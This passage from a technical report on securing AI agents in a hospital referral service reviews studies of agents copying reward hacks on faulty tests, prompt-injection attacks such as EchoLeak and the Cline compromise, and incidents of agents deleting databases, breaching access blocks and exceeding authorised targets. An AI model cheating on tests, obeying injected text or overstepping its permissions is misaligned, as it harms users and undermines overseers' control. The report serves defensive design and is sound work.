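Nobody has measured *q* in real projects, so the study shows where faults could spread but not whether they do. The calculation also does not account for the order of events. It links one change to as many as 731 others over seven months, although no project ever had more than 139 changes open at once. The model does not describe running services, so the hospital cannot use it to predict how far an error from a misread letter will spread. The hospital could ask the gateway's maintainers how many agent-written changes they keep open at a time and how they test those changes together.

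### When agents copy a bad example

Agents can also pass on ways of working to each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that produced the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

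When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Cheating also spread when the cheat was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 that saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

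This behaviour combines a cascade with a common cause, because the example passes from agent to agent and spreads widely when many agents run on models with the same weakness. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its competitor, so the hospital should test the exact version it uses.

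Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A similar situation could arise in office work. Suppose a hospital's calendar accepts a booking only if the agent ticks "patient contacted", even for patients with no telephone number. One copy of the booking agent ticks the box without contacting the patient, and other copies see in a shared log that the calendar accepted the booking. The hospital could reduce the risk by fixing the rule, giving agents a way to report it and removing rejected work from the log.

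It could also start a fresh copy of the agent for each referral. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

### Barriers between components

Besides collecting 150 incidents, Paul and Nandy tested ways to contain failures. They built a six-component system that searched documents, wrote answers and used outside tools. They then deliberately caused 23 faults, one for each failure mode they had identified, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each protective measure.

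| Measure | How it works | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in 30 seconds, it stops calling a component and returns a prepared reply | A failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds, and prepared replies for 30 seconds after it trips |
| Isolation | Each component has its own memory, connections and allowance of requests | A failure affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
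| Quality gate | A program checks the content of an output before passing it on | It caught 73% of silent degradation | A median of 120 milliseconds per request |
| Typed interface | A program rejects data in the wrong form | Failures between components fell by 92% | 5 to 15 milliseconds per connection |

The typed interface is the simplest protection against the "none reported" fault. If the warning box accepts only symptoms from a fixed list, the program rejects "none reported" immediately. Checking is harder for a quality gate, which must determine whether a correctly formatted record is also true. An extra 120 milliseconds would not matter for a referral, but it might for card payments.

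An ordinary circuit breaker responds to error messages, but AI components often return bad answers without an error message. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that the breaker also respond to falling quality. The hospital would also have to change the threshold. Letters arrive every 8.6 seconds on average, so the reader handles only three or four in 30 seconds. A breaker that opens only after five failures in that time would stay closed even if every letter failed. Three failures in a row would be a more sensible limit.

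The percentages probably overstate how well the measures work. The researchers compared them with a system that had only basic monitoring, which they acknowledge is a weak baseline. Many companies already retry failed requests with a growing delay between attempts, and the experiment did not test how much the new measures add to that. The faults also came from the same list of failure modes that the measures were meant to address, and no single measure dealt with more than 40% of them. Real services may have many more components than the one tested.

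According to the ranking, the hospital's worst failure, silent omissions by the letter reader, is expected to affect 4,200 referrals a year. Even if a quality gate did immediately stop 73% of such faults, about 1,100 referrals would still be affected, so the hospital would also need the separate search for warning words.

Retries need limits because they can turn a small fault into an overload. If every program retries a failed request three times without waiting, a failing model receives four times its normal traffic. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds saturated a US Federal Aviation Administration network and led to a nationwide halt on departures. The suspected trigger was a new router at one site.

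### When an AI provider goes down

Barriers that keep a failure from spreading cannot replace a model that has stopped working. Anthropic had an outage on the same day as the aviation authority's. One of the two official notices Hochstein links to covers the Claude app, Claude Code and the API that customers' software uses to call the models. Five days later, Hochstein had found no published explanation. Without one, customers could not tell which alternatives would have shared the fault.

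Earlier outages differed in how much they took down:

- On November 14, 2025, one model returned errors for 50 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for requests to Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025). A customer could have switched to another Claude model.
- Four days later, the Claude app had errors for about three hours. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) quotes Anthropic as attributing them to an outside vendor. A second AI provider that relied on the same vendor might have failed too.
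- On February 25, 2026, two models had problems for two hours and 24 minutes, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) does not list the programming interface among the affected services.
- On May 4, 2026, two models had errors for 46 minutes, and that time the interface was affected as well, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026).
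- On May 15, 2026, the interface had problems for 88 minutes. The outage tracker Pingoru (2026) quotes an update from 48 minutes in, when Claude Opus 4.7 had recovered but Sonnet 4.6 had not.

These examples are not a complete record and cannot supply a yearly rate. "Elevated errors" may also mean that some requests still succeeded. But they do help to compare the hospital's options:

| Fallback | When it helps | Main weakness | Possible use |
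|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | One model fails | It stops if the whole provider does | Any step, after testing |
| A second provider | The first provider fails | It may share a gateway, a vendor or the same misreadings | Any step, after testing with its own prompts |
| A smaller model on the hospital's computers | The internet, the gateway or every outside provider fails | It probably makes more mistakes and needs enough hardware for the busiest hour | Reading typed letters, with more transfers to clerks |
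| Ordinary rules | Every model fails | They find only what programmers thought to list | Searching typed letters for warning words |
| Manual work | Most of the software fails | It is slow and needs trained staff at short notice | Urgent referrals |

A second provider is the most complete replacement, but only if the hospital can reach it without the shared gateway. It also needs enough spare capacity, because the first provider's other customers may switch to it at the same time. The simpler options do less but share fewer weaknesses with the hosted model. For example, a list of warning words will not misread a letter the way two language models both might.

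Combining a simple program with human readers may work best. The hospital plans to book urgent patients by telephone during an outage, but without the model that reads the letters, nobody knows which patients are urgent. About 417 letters arrive in an average hour. At one minute a letter, reading them all would take seven nurses, and booking the 42 urgent patients would take more than four clerks. If a simple program searched the typed letters for warning words and flagged 15% of them, nurses would read those 50 letters and the 83 handwritten ones, which would take just over two nurses. The remaining letters could wait for the model to return. If the outage lasted more than two hours, a nurse would read them, since some warnings would use words that are not on the list.

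### Rehearsing at full load

A fallback that works for ten test letters may fail with hundreds. The second provider may limit how many requests a new customer can send each minute, and letters may form a long queue for the local model. Demand is also higher than average at busy times. If doctors sent all 10,000 letters within eight working hours, 1,250 would arrive every hour. Even with the word search, the hospital would need about seven nurses and more than twelve clerks, three times as many as it would need at the average rate.

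Recovery can also cause an overload. A two-hour outage at the average arrival rate leaves 833 referrals waiting. If the normal service can process 500 an hour while 417 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog takes ten hours. The hospital should process urgent referrals first and release the others gradually. A rehearsal should continue until the queue is empty.

The hospital could send a small share of letters through the second provider every day, which would reveal expired passwords and outdated prompts but not a lack of capacity. To test capacity, it should switch all its traffic for an hour several times a year, at a busy time when extra staff are present. It should first try this with copies of old letters and a separate calendar, because rehearsals can themselves cause problems. Hochstein reports that in November 2026, services at Workday's recovery site unexpectedly wrote to its live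 databases.

The insurer has to take part as well, because its approval agent uses the same hosted model. A hospital that switches smoothly to another provider may still have to wait for payment decisions. The two organisations could agree in advance that the insurer will pay for urgent referrals during an outage and review them afterwards. The rehearsal would then test whether the insurer's staff know about the agreement.

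## Keeping outside content from steering AI components

The hospital has to limit what any letter can make its software do. A second model provider or a clerk with a telephone helps when a component fails by accident, but offers little protection against a forged letter that makes the booking agent cancel appointments, since a backup model would read the same letter.

### Why a model has no dependable boundary

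Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a command into a box meant for a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. A language model receives the hospital's prompt and the doctor's letter without this separation, as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Training can make it more likely to follow the hospital's prompt over the letter, but does not guarantee that it will.

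In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He compares a model to a deputy whom an outsider can always trick into misusing his authority. He adds that language models may be a poor fit for services that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

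Commands are also an unreliable sign of an attack. A genuine letter may ask the hospital to telephone the patient's daughter, while a hostile one may contain only false statements. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines prompt injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one of the paper's cases, a buyer submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, although the user has told the agent to rely on the order record, which authorises $899.99.

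Under this definition, a family doctor who exaggerates a patient's pain is giving false information about something doctors are entitled to describe, and the hospital needs other evidence to detect the exaggeration. A letter stating that the hospital has already approved a particular slot is an injection, even if it contains no command.

### A forged letter in the referral service

Suppose someone adds a sentence to a referral letter, perhaps in white type that staff cannot see, asking for other patients' appointments to be cancelled.

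1. The hospital's software places the letter after its own prompt and sends both to the hosted model.
2. The letter reader has no access to the calendar, so it cannot cancel anything. But it may copy the request into the patient's record as if it were part of the complaint.
3. The booking agent receives the record from the hospital's own system and may trust it more than a stranger's letter. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect when they presented a false claim as company policy.
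4. The booking agent can change the calendar. If it follows the sentence, it cancels the appointments.
5. The insurer's approval agent reads the same record, so the sentence also reaches a second organisation.

The hospital's separation of reading from booking fails here because free text passes between the two. Giving the booking agent the original letter would help it catch the reader's mistakes but would also make the attack easier. Instead, a separate checker with no access to the calendar could compare the record with the letter.

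### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how an outsider could steal confidential information by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the confidential information, and the employee's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image.

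The attack passed several safeguards. A filter for injected instructions missed the email because the text seemed to be written for a human reader. Software that removed outside links missed some ways of writing them. Copilot's web page could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source.

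According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers discovered the vulnerability and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and it was publicly disclosed on June 11. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but only the researchers who found it are known to have carried it out, and Microsoft found no affected customers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen simpler versions in about a dozen products. The severity is also disputed, with Microsoft scoring it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

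Willison calls the underlying weakness the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The hospital can check each component on its map for this combination. The letter reader cannot send anything out. The booking agent would have all three if it sent confirmation messages and read free text from letters, so the hospital should remove at least one. Copilot customers could not remove one themselves, since Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

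*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

### From one company's software to its users' computers

In February 2026 an attack on software from Cline, a company that makes an AI programming assistant, reached users' computers. Cline manages its code on GitHub, a site where anyone can report a fault. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), in December 2025 the company assigned an AI agent to sort these reports and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could therefore write a report that made the agent run whatever commands they chose.

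The agent could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the program that built new releases every night and held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker could leave altered files in the storage, wait for the release program to load them, and then take the credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline did nothing until he published it on February 9. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and tried to cancel its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On February 17 someone used the remaining credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads, although one machine can download a program more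 than once.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no stolen user data, but the same route could have delivered something harmful. Cline's account establishes that the route was open and the credential was exposed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) gives a more tentative account of how the intruder got in, saying they "reportedly" used prompt injection.

The hospital could ask the gateway's maintainers whether any agent that reads public messages shares storage or credentials with their release process. It should also treat suppliers' replies as outside text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had tried to counter abuse by sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from users' computers, and that it said in December 2026 it would stop.

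### What each defence protects and costs

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences, such as filters, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic defences rule out a particular result whatever the model does, for example by denying it access to a file.

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences against attacks that another language model improved over up to 12 rounds. The table gives some of the results for a personal assistant running on DeepSeek V4 Flash in a simulated set of everyday apps. The last column compares the number of tokens processed, which roughly determines the cost.

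| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Normal work completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1× |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can recognise it | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 20.8% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| DataSentinel | Filters out suspected injections | 41.7% | 77.1% | 1.04× |
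| MELON | Looks for actions that do not depend on the user's request | 35.4% | 65.1% | 1.67× |
| DRIFT | Removes suspicious text and checks actions against a plan | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
| CaMeL | Tracks which data may reach which action | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

With only about 50 attacks, one success changes the attack success rate by two percentage points, so small differences mean little. None of the eight defences gave strong protection while keeping the system as useful as normal.

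Model training is convenient for the hospital because the supplier does the work, but the hospital needs its own tests to see how well the training works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) describes training that held the average success rate of six kinds of adaptive attack to 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on another, while preserving most of the models' usefulness. Models on general sale did not reach that level in Wang and colleagues' tests, where more than 20% of attacks worked on each of the three most resistant models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Newer models may do better, although PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in that result.

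Filters work best on text that openly gives the agent a new task. Zhang and colleagues tested DRIFT's filter alone on 90 cases with five models. It cut successful attacks from 17.0% to 6.6%, and the agents still completed 98% of normal tasks. With the filter, attacks that told the agent what to aim for succeeded only 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for attacks that made false claims about the current situation. The filter also removed legitimate text in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs. At those rates, the hospital would lose part of 110 to 480 letters a day. Sending 480 letters to clerks would nearly fill the limit of 500 transfers, leaving little room for the letters that the reader misreads.

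CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates reading from acting much more strictly than the hospital does. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program for the task before it receives any outside text. A second model reads the outside text, but it has no tools and can only fill in values the program requires. Ordinary software runs the program, records the source of each value, and checks before every action whether values from that source may be used there. In the referral service, a letter could supply a symptom but could not add a cancellation to the program.

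This protects well but makes an assistant much less useful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CaMeL cut successful attacks to 1.3%, but agents completed only 13.3% of normal tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. On a set of command-line tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests, it stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Those perfect security scores may overstate its protection, because the researchers had trouble delivering some attacks to it.

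The loss of usefulness probably comes largely from tasks where an agent must read something before it can choose the next step. Booking an appointment is more predictable, so the hospital's programmers could write the steps once, without a planning model. The booking system should then lose much less usefulness than a general assistant would. CaMeL still cannot verify that a permitted value is true, so a letter could exaggerate the symptoms of the patient it concerns.

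A simpler kind of control restricts which tools an agent may use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one called Progent and found that 2.6% of attacks designed to defeat it succeeded. Usefulness under attack fell by about half in two of the three applications, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher success rate, 15.4%, because their attacks used tools that the task already required and changed only a detail such as the amount. A rule that lets the booking agent use the calendar has the same weakness unless it also controls which appointment the agent may change.

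Human approval can cover actions that software cannot judge. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that drafts an email but leaves the user to send it. Approving all 10,000 daily bookings at 30 seconds each would take clerks 83 hours a day. Approving only changes to other patients' appointments would take just over three hours, assuming 200 changes a day at one minute each. Clerks should see the calendar entry and the original letter, because a forged letter can also affect how the agent explains its proposed action.

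### Why one failure in 100 is too many

A defence that fails once in 100 attempts seems strong, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A hundred forged letters would make up only 1% of the hospital's letters on one day.

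| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds down to 1%, the defence could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. None of the benchmarks above is large enough to confirm such a low rate.

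Real attempts are rarely independent. If a letter fails because the filter recognises its wording, sending the same letter again may never work. But an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the wording may have a better chance every time, which would make 63% too low.

Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their methods. Suppose the hospital notices one failed attempt in ten and immediately blocks the attacker. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%, however many letters they planned to send. This assumes that the attacker cannot return under another name.

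### Why an average on fixed attacks says little

Developers usually test a defence on a published collection of attacks and report the average attack success rate. *AutoDojo* (2026) argues that these collections contain fixed, handwritten texts, whereas an attacker can adjust the text until it works. In its method, a language model proposes better attacks, with the success or failure of each attempt as the only feedback required. The defences MELON and DRIFT had reported attack success rates near zero on the older benchmark AgentDojo. Against *AutoDojo*'s attacks, the rates were 35.4% and 22.9%.

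An average also hides the weak point that an attacker would look for. DRIFT's filter let through 6.6% of attacks overall, but 12.1% of those that used false claims about the current situation. If attempts were independent, ten attacks of this kind would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 22% for ten that openly tried to change the agent's aim.

Test results also depend on which model writes the attacks. When Wang and colleagues used a GPT model, only 29% of the attacks worked, partly because it refused to write some of them. With each of three other models, at least 50% worked. An assessor who relied on a model that refused would overrate the defence. So might one whose scoring method counted too few runs as compromised. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacked runs counted as compromised when a language model judged them, compared with 15.4% under a fixed rule.

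### Requirements and how to test them

The hospital's main rule can be that no unverified text may trigger an outside action without an independent check. An outside action changes the calendar, sends a message or affects another organisation. Text counts as verified only if the hospital has confirmed who sent it and that the sender is authorised to decide the matter. The check must use information that the letter cannot change, such as the hospital's patient register. Having a second language model read the same letter would not be an independent check.

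An assessor could test this rule and five others on a copy of the service with invented patients:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| No unverified text triggers an outside action without an independent check | Replace the booking agent with a short program that requests forbidden cancellations and messages. The check must refuse every one |
| The letter reader has no tools, and the booking agent receives only values from fixed lists | Inspect the reader's permissions, then replace its output with free text. The interface must reject it |
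| The patient's identity, the appointment and the recipient of any message come from the hospital's own records | Send letters that contradict the records, and trace the origin of each value the booking agent uses |
| Patient data goes only to approved recipients | Add a patient with a unique invented name, attack the service and search all outgoing traffic for the name |
| Staff can block a sender within five minutes of a suspicious attempt | Send attacks without warning staff, then measure how many they notice and how quickly they act |
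| The letter reader still meets its ordinary targets with every defence switched on | Process normal letters, including some with legitimate requests, and count errors and transfers |

The first test assumes the attacker already controls the booking agent, so its result does not depend on how well the assessor writes attacks. The hospital can demand a perfect score because ordinary software does the checking.

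The assessor should also let skilled testers who know all the defences make, say, 1,000 attempts. The report should give the success rate for each type of attack, and count separately how often an agent requested a forbidden action and how often the action went through. Wang and colleagues count the request alone as a successful attack, which is right for judging an agent but can overstate the harm where a later check would have blocked the action.

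When the model's supplier releases an update, the hospital has to repeat the skilled testers' attempts and the test on normal letters. The first test didn't involve the model, so the hospital can keep that result until someone changes the calendar software or the check.

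## Granting and limiting an AI agent's authority

The calendar software can block a forbidden cancellation only if the hospital has decided what the booking agent may do. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but trusting the agent no more than an unknown program. Following the principle of least privilege, the hospital then gives the agent only the permissions that the described work requires, and other software enforces them.

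### Three incidents and their causes

In April 2026 an AI programming assistant deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The same command wiped the company's backups at its cloud provider, Railway, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Botcrawl reports that the agent was working on a test copy when a credential failed, so it used another that it found in an unrelated file. That credential gave wider access than the company expected. The agent should have stopped and asked, but narrower access would have prevented the damage, as it would have when Replit's assistant deleted a database in 2025.

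In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved non-public files, although OpenAI found no evidence that it read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noted the breach internally by August 12 but did not tell the agency until September 10, almost twelve weeks after it happened. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that the government also plans to make AI companies report hacks.

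In this case, the agent treated a research task as permission to enter places closed to the public. This may be more serious than a misread instruction, because an entry in the AI Incident Database describes the agent getting past repeated access blocks.

Faulty isolation contributed more to four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the test environment connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, then downloaded user data and deleted records.

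Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also blames the models for recklessness and for explaining away evidence that the systems were real. The instructions did not state which systems were in scope. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no isolation failure. The model still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The hospital should therefore treat internet access as a separate permission and grant it as deliberately as access to the calendar.

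An agent with more access than its task requires needs narrower credentials. An agent that may misread its task needs a list of permitted targets and a rule that ends the attempt when a system refuses access. To test whether the agent's environment is isolated, staff can run a short program inside it that tries to reach an outside address, and start the agent only if the program cannot connect.

### Granting access

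The hospital can set up the booking agent's access in six steps:

1. Give every running copy of the agent its own identity, tied to the department responsible for it. If the agent used a clerk's login, the calendar's log would show the clerk making bookings that the clerk never saw.
2. For each referral, issue a new credential that works only for that patient and expires after ten minutes.
3. List the systems and actions the agent may use, and refuse everything else.
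4. Limit how many actions it may take in an hour and how much money it may spend.
5. Make as many of its actions as possible reversible.
6. Require a person's approval for actions that staff cannot undo, or leave those actions to staff.

People often skip the first two steps because lending an agent a password or a permanent access key is quicker. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who copies it from a file or a log can use it too. An early expiry limits how long a stolen credential works. The hospital can also require the user of a credential to prove that it holds a separate secret key, which makes a copied credential useless on its own. Separate software should attach credentials to the agent's requests, so the agent never handles them and cannot find a stronger one in a file.

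An agent's spending should be limited over more than one time period. Suppose model calls cost five cents a referral, or $500 on a normal day. A cap of $100 an hour would cover the busiest hour, when 1,250 referrals cost $62.50, but a program stuck in a loop could still spend $4,800 over a weekend. Adding a cap of $750 a day reduces that to $1,500. When the agent reaches a cap, referrals should go to clerks, because otherwise someone could stop all bookings by using up the agent's budget.

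A refusal can also do harm. In an example from *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a person's AI assistant pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the person's complete bank history. Blocking that demand counts as a security success, but the person loses the deposit. The paper proposes that the permission include a compensating action, a step that makes up for an earlier one. The booking agent could cause similar harm if it gave up a patient's old slot and the calendar then refused the new one. The calendar should keep the old slot until it has confirmed the replacement.

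All these checks must be outside the agent and must not depend on its explanation of its actions. When Anthropic tested monitors on its incidents, those that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

### The booking agent's permissions

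The table uses invented limits. Its last column assumes that an intruder controls every copy of the agent for an hour before staff stop it.

| Permission | Limit that other software enforces | Approval | Largest harm in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a referral record | Only the current referral; at most 1,500 referrals an hour | None | The intruder reads 1,500 patients' records |
| Search for free slots | 20 searches per referral, without other patients' names | None | The calendar becomes slow for staff |
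| Book an appointment | One per referral, within the time limit for its urgency | None | 1,500 patients get the wrong clinic, about 150 of them urgent |
| Move the same patient's appointment | One per referral; the calendar keeps the old slot for 24 hours | None | 1,500 patients lose a date they needed, unless staff restore it within 24 hours |
| Move another patient's appointment | Routine appointments only, 30 a day | A clerk, every time | 30 routine patients wait longer, if clerks approve every request |
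| Cancel an appointment | The agent has no access | Clerks do this themselves | None through the agent |
| Request payment from the insurer | One per referral, in fixed fields, to the insurer's address only | None | The insurer makes 1,500 wrong decisions, which staff must appeal |
| Call the hosted model | $100 an hour and $750 a day | None | The hospital loses $100 and clerks take over the bookings |

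Ordinary booking is the most dangerous permission in the table, because it affects the most urgent patients and no clerk sees the result. The hospital cannot set the limit much below 1,500 at busy times, but it could allow only 100 bookings an hour at night. These limits contain a sudden takeover better than a slow fault, because an agent that sends a few patients to the wrong clinic every hour stays within all of them.

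Separate limits on each action can also miss harm from a combination of actions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that authorising each action does not ensure that the whole sequence is authorised. For example, the booking agent is allowed to read a patient's record and to send the insurer a payment request. If the request had a free-text box, the agent could use it to reveal an unrelated diagnosis without breaking either rule, but fixed fields prevent this.

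### Approval by a person

A clerk can catch mistakes that depend on facts the software lacks, such as a patient already being on the way to the hospital. Approval can also stop an obvious disaster. Anyone at PocketOS asked to approve deleting the live database and its backups would probably have refused, which would have prevented the deletion if Railway's software had waited for the answer.

Frequent requests for access make people less careful. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which a criminal sends repeated login prompts until the victim taps "allow". An agent that keeps asking for access can train its users to approve requests in the same way. NIST gives no figures for how quickly attention declines, so the hospital has to measure it.

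Suppose the booking agent asks to move another patient's appointment 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is wrong, or 73 a year. If the hospital allows ten wrong moves a year, clerks must catch 63 of the 73, or 86%. They would see a wrong request about once every five days, among a thousand good ones, and could easily stop checking. If the hospital kept more slots free for urgent cases, so that the agent needed to ask only 20 times a day, about seven requests a year would be wrong, and the hospital would stay within its limit even if the clerks caught none of them.

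The hospital can check whether clerks are paying attention by adding a fake bad request each day, which the calendar would never carry out. The approval screen should offer only "yes" and "no", since NIST warns that agents can use approval requests to ask people for passwords. SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommends that each request make sense without the conversation that led to it. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person reviews the planned actions in advance. When a clinic closes for a day, a clerk could approve moving 40 appointments at once, although one bad move would be easier to miss in a long list.

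Approval also delays care. If 20 requests a day wait half an hour each, patients wait ten hours in total. A half-hour wait hardly matters for an appointment next month, but it could for one this afternoon. A request made in the evening may wait until morning. The agent should therefore hold the best slot that needs no approval while it waits. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the request could go to a nurse on duty, but the agent should never treat the lack of an answer as approval.

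### Proving for whom an agent acts

The insurer's approval agent sometimes needs a test result before it can decide on payment. An agent without access to a record may ask one that has access, which then treats the request as legitimate, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns. The hospital therefore needs proof that the agent acts for the insurer and that the insurer may see this particular result. The exchange could work like this:

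1. When the hospital asks the insurer to pay for a referral, the hospital's authorisation server issues a permit. It names the insurer, the referral, the purpose and the records the insurer may request. The server adds a digital signature, which lets others detect any alteration.
2. The insurer's agent sends the permit with its request. It also sends a credential in which the insurer confirms that the agent makes payment decisions on its behalf.
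3. The hospital's record server verifies both signatures and makes the agent prove that it holds the secret key for its credential.
4. The record server looks up the original referral. It checks that the referral is still open, that the patient still has this insurer and that the payment decision requires the test result.
5. The record server sends the result and logs which agent asked, for whom and under which permit.

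*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further limits a permit can include, such as an expiry time, a maximum number of handoffs and required approval by several people. The hospital could make the permit expire after a day, forbid the insurer from passing it to another company and require two approvals for psychiatric records.

The fourth step is necessary because a signature proves only what the hospital authorised when it issued the permit. If the patient changes insurer an hour later, the signature remains valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work already under way, so a check at the start of a long task is not enough.

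The hospital can adapt a test from *EAIR* (2026) in which an assistant that can search only a public directory has to ask a more privileged agent for help. The private fields contain unique marker strings, and the person making the request never asks for private data, so any marker in the reply means private data has leaked. The hospital could put markers in an invented patient's unrelated records and check whether any reach the insurer.

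### Why every handoff needs the original authorisation

In July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to clean up one project folder. A subagent, which is an agent that does part of a task for another agent, deleted most of the user's home folder. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this incident and measures how often agents lose a user's restrictions when they delegate work.

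Each of the 600 office tasks required agents to prepare something but leave certain actions for the user to approve. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it. No task involved an attacker. Agents worked alone, as equals, or in hierarchies where supervisors divided the task among workers. The table gives averages for five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
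|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two, four or eight equal agents | 86–87% | 0.6–0.8% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
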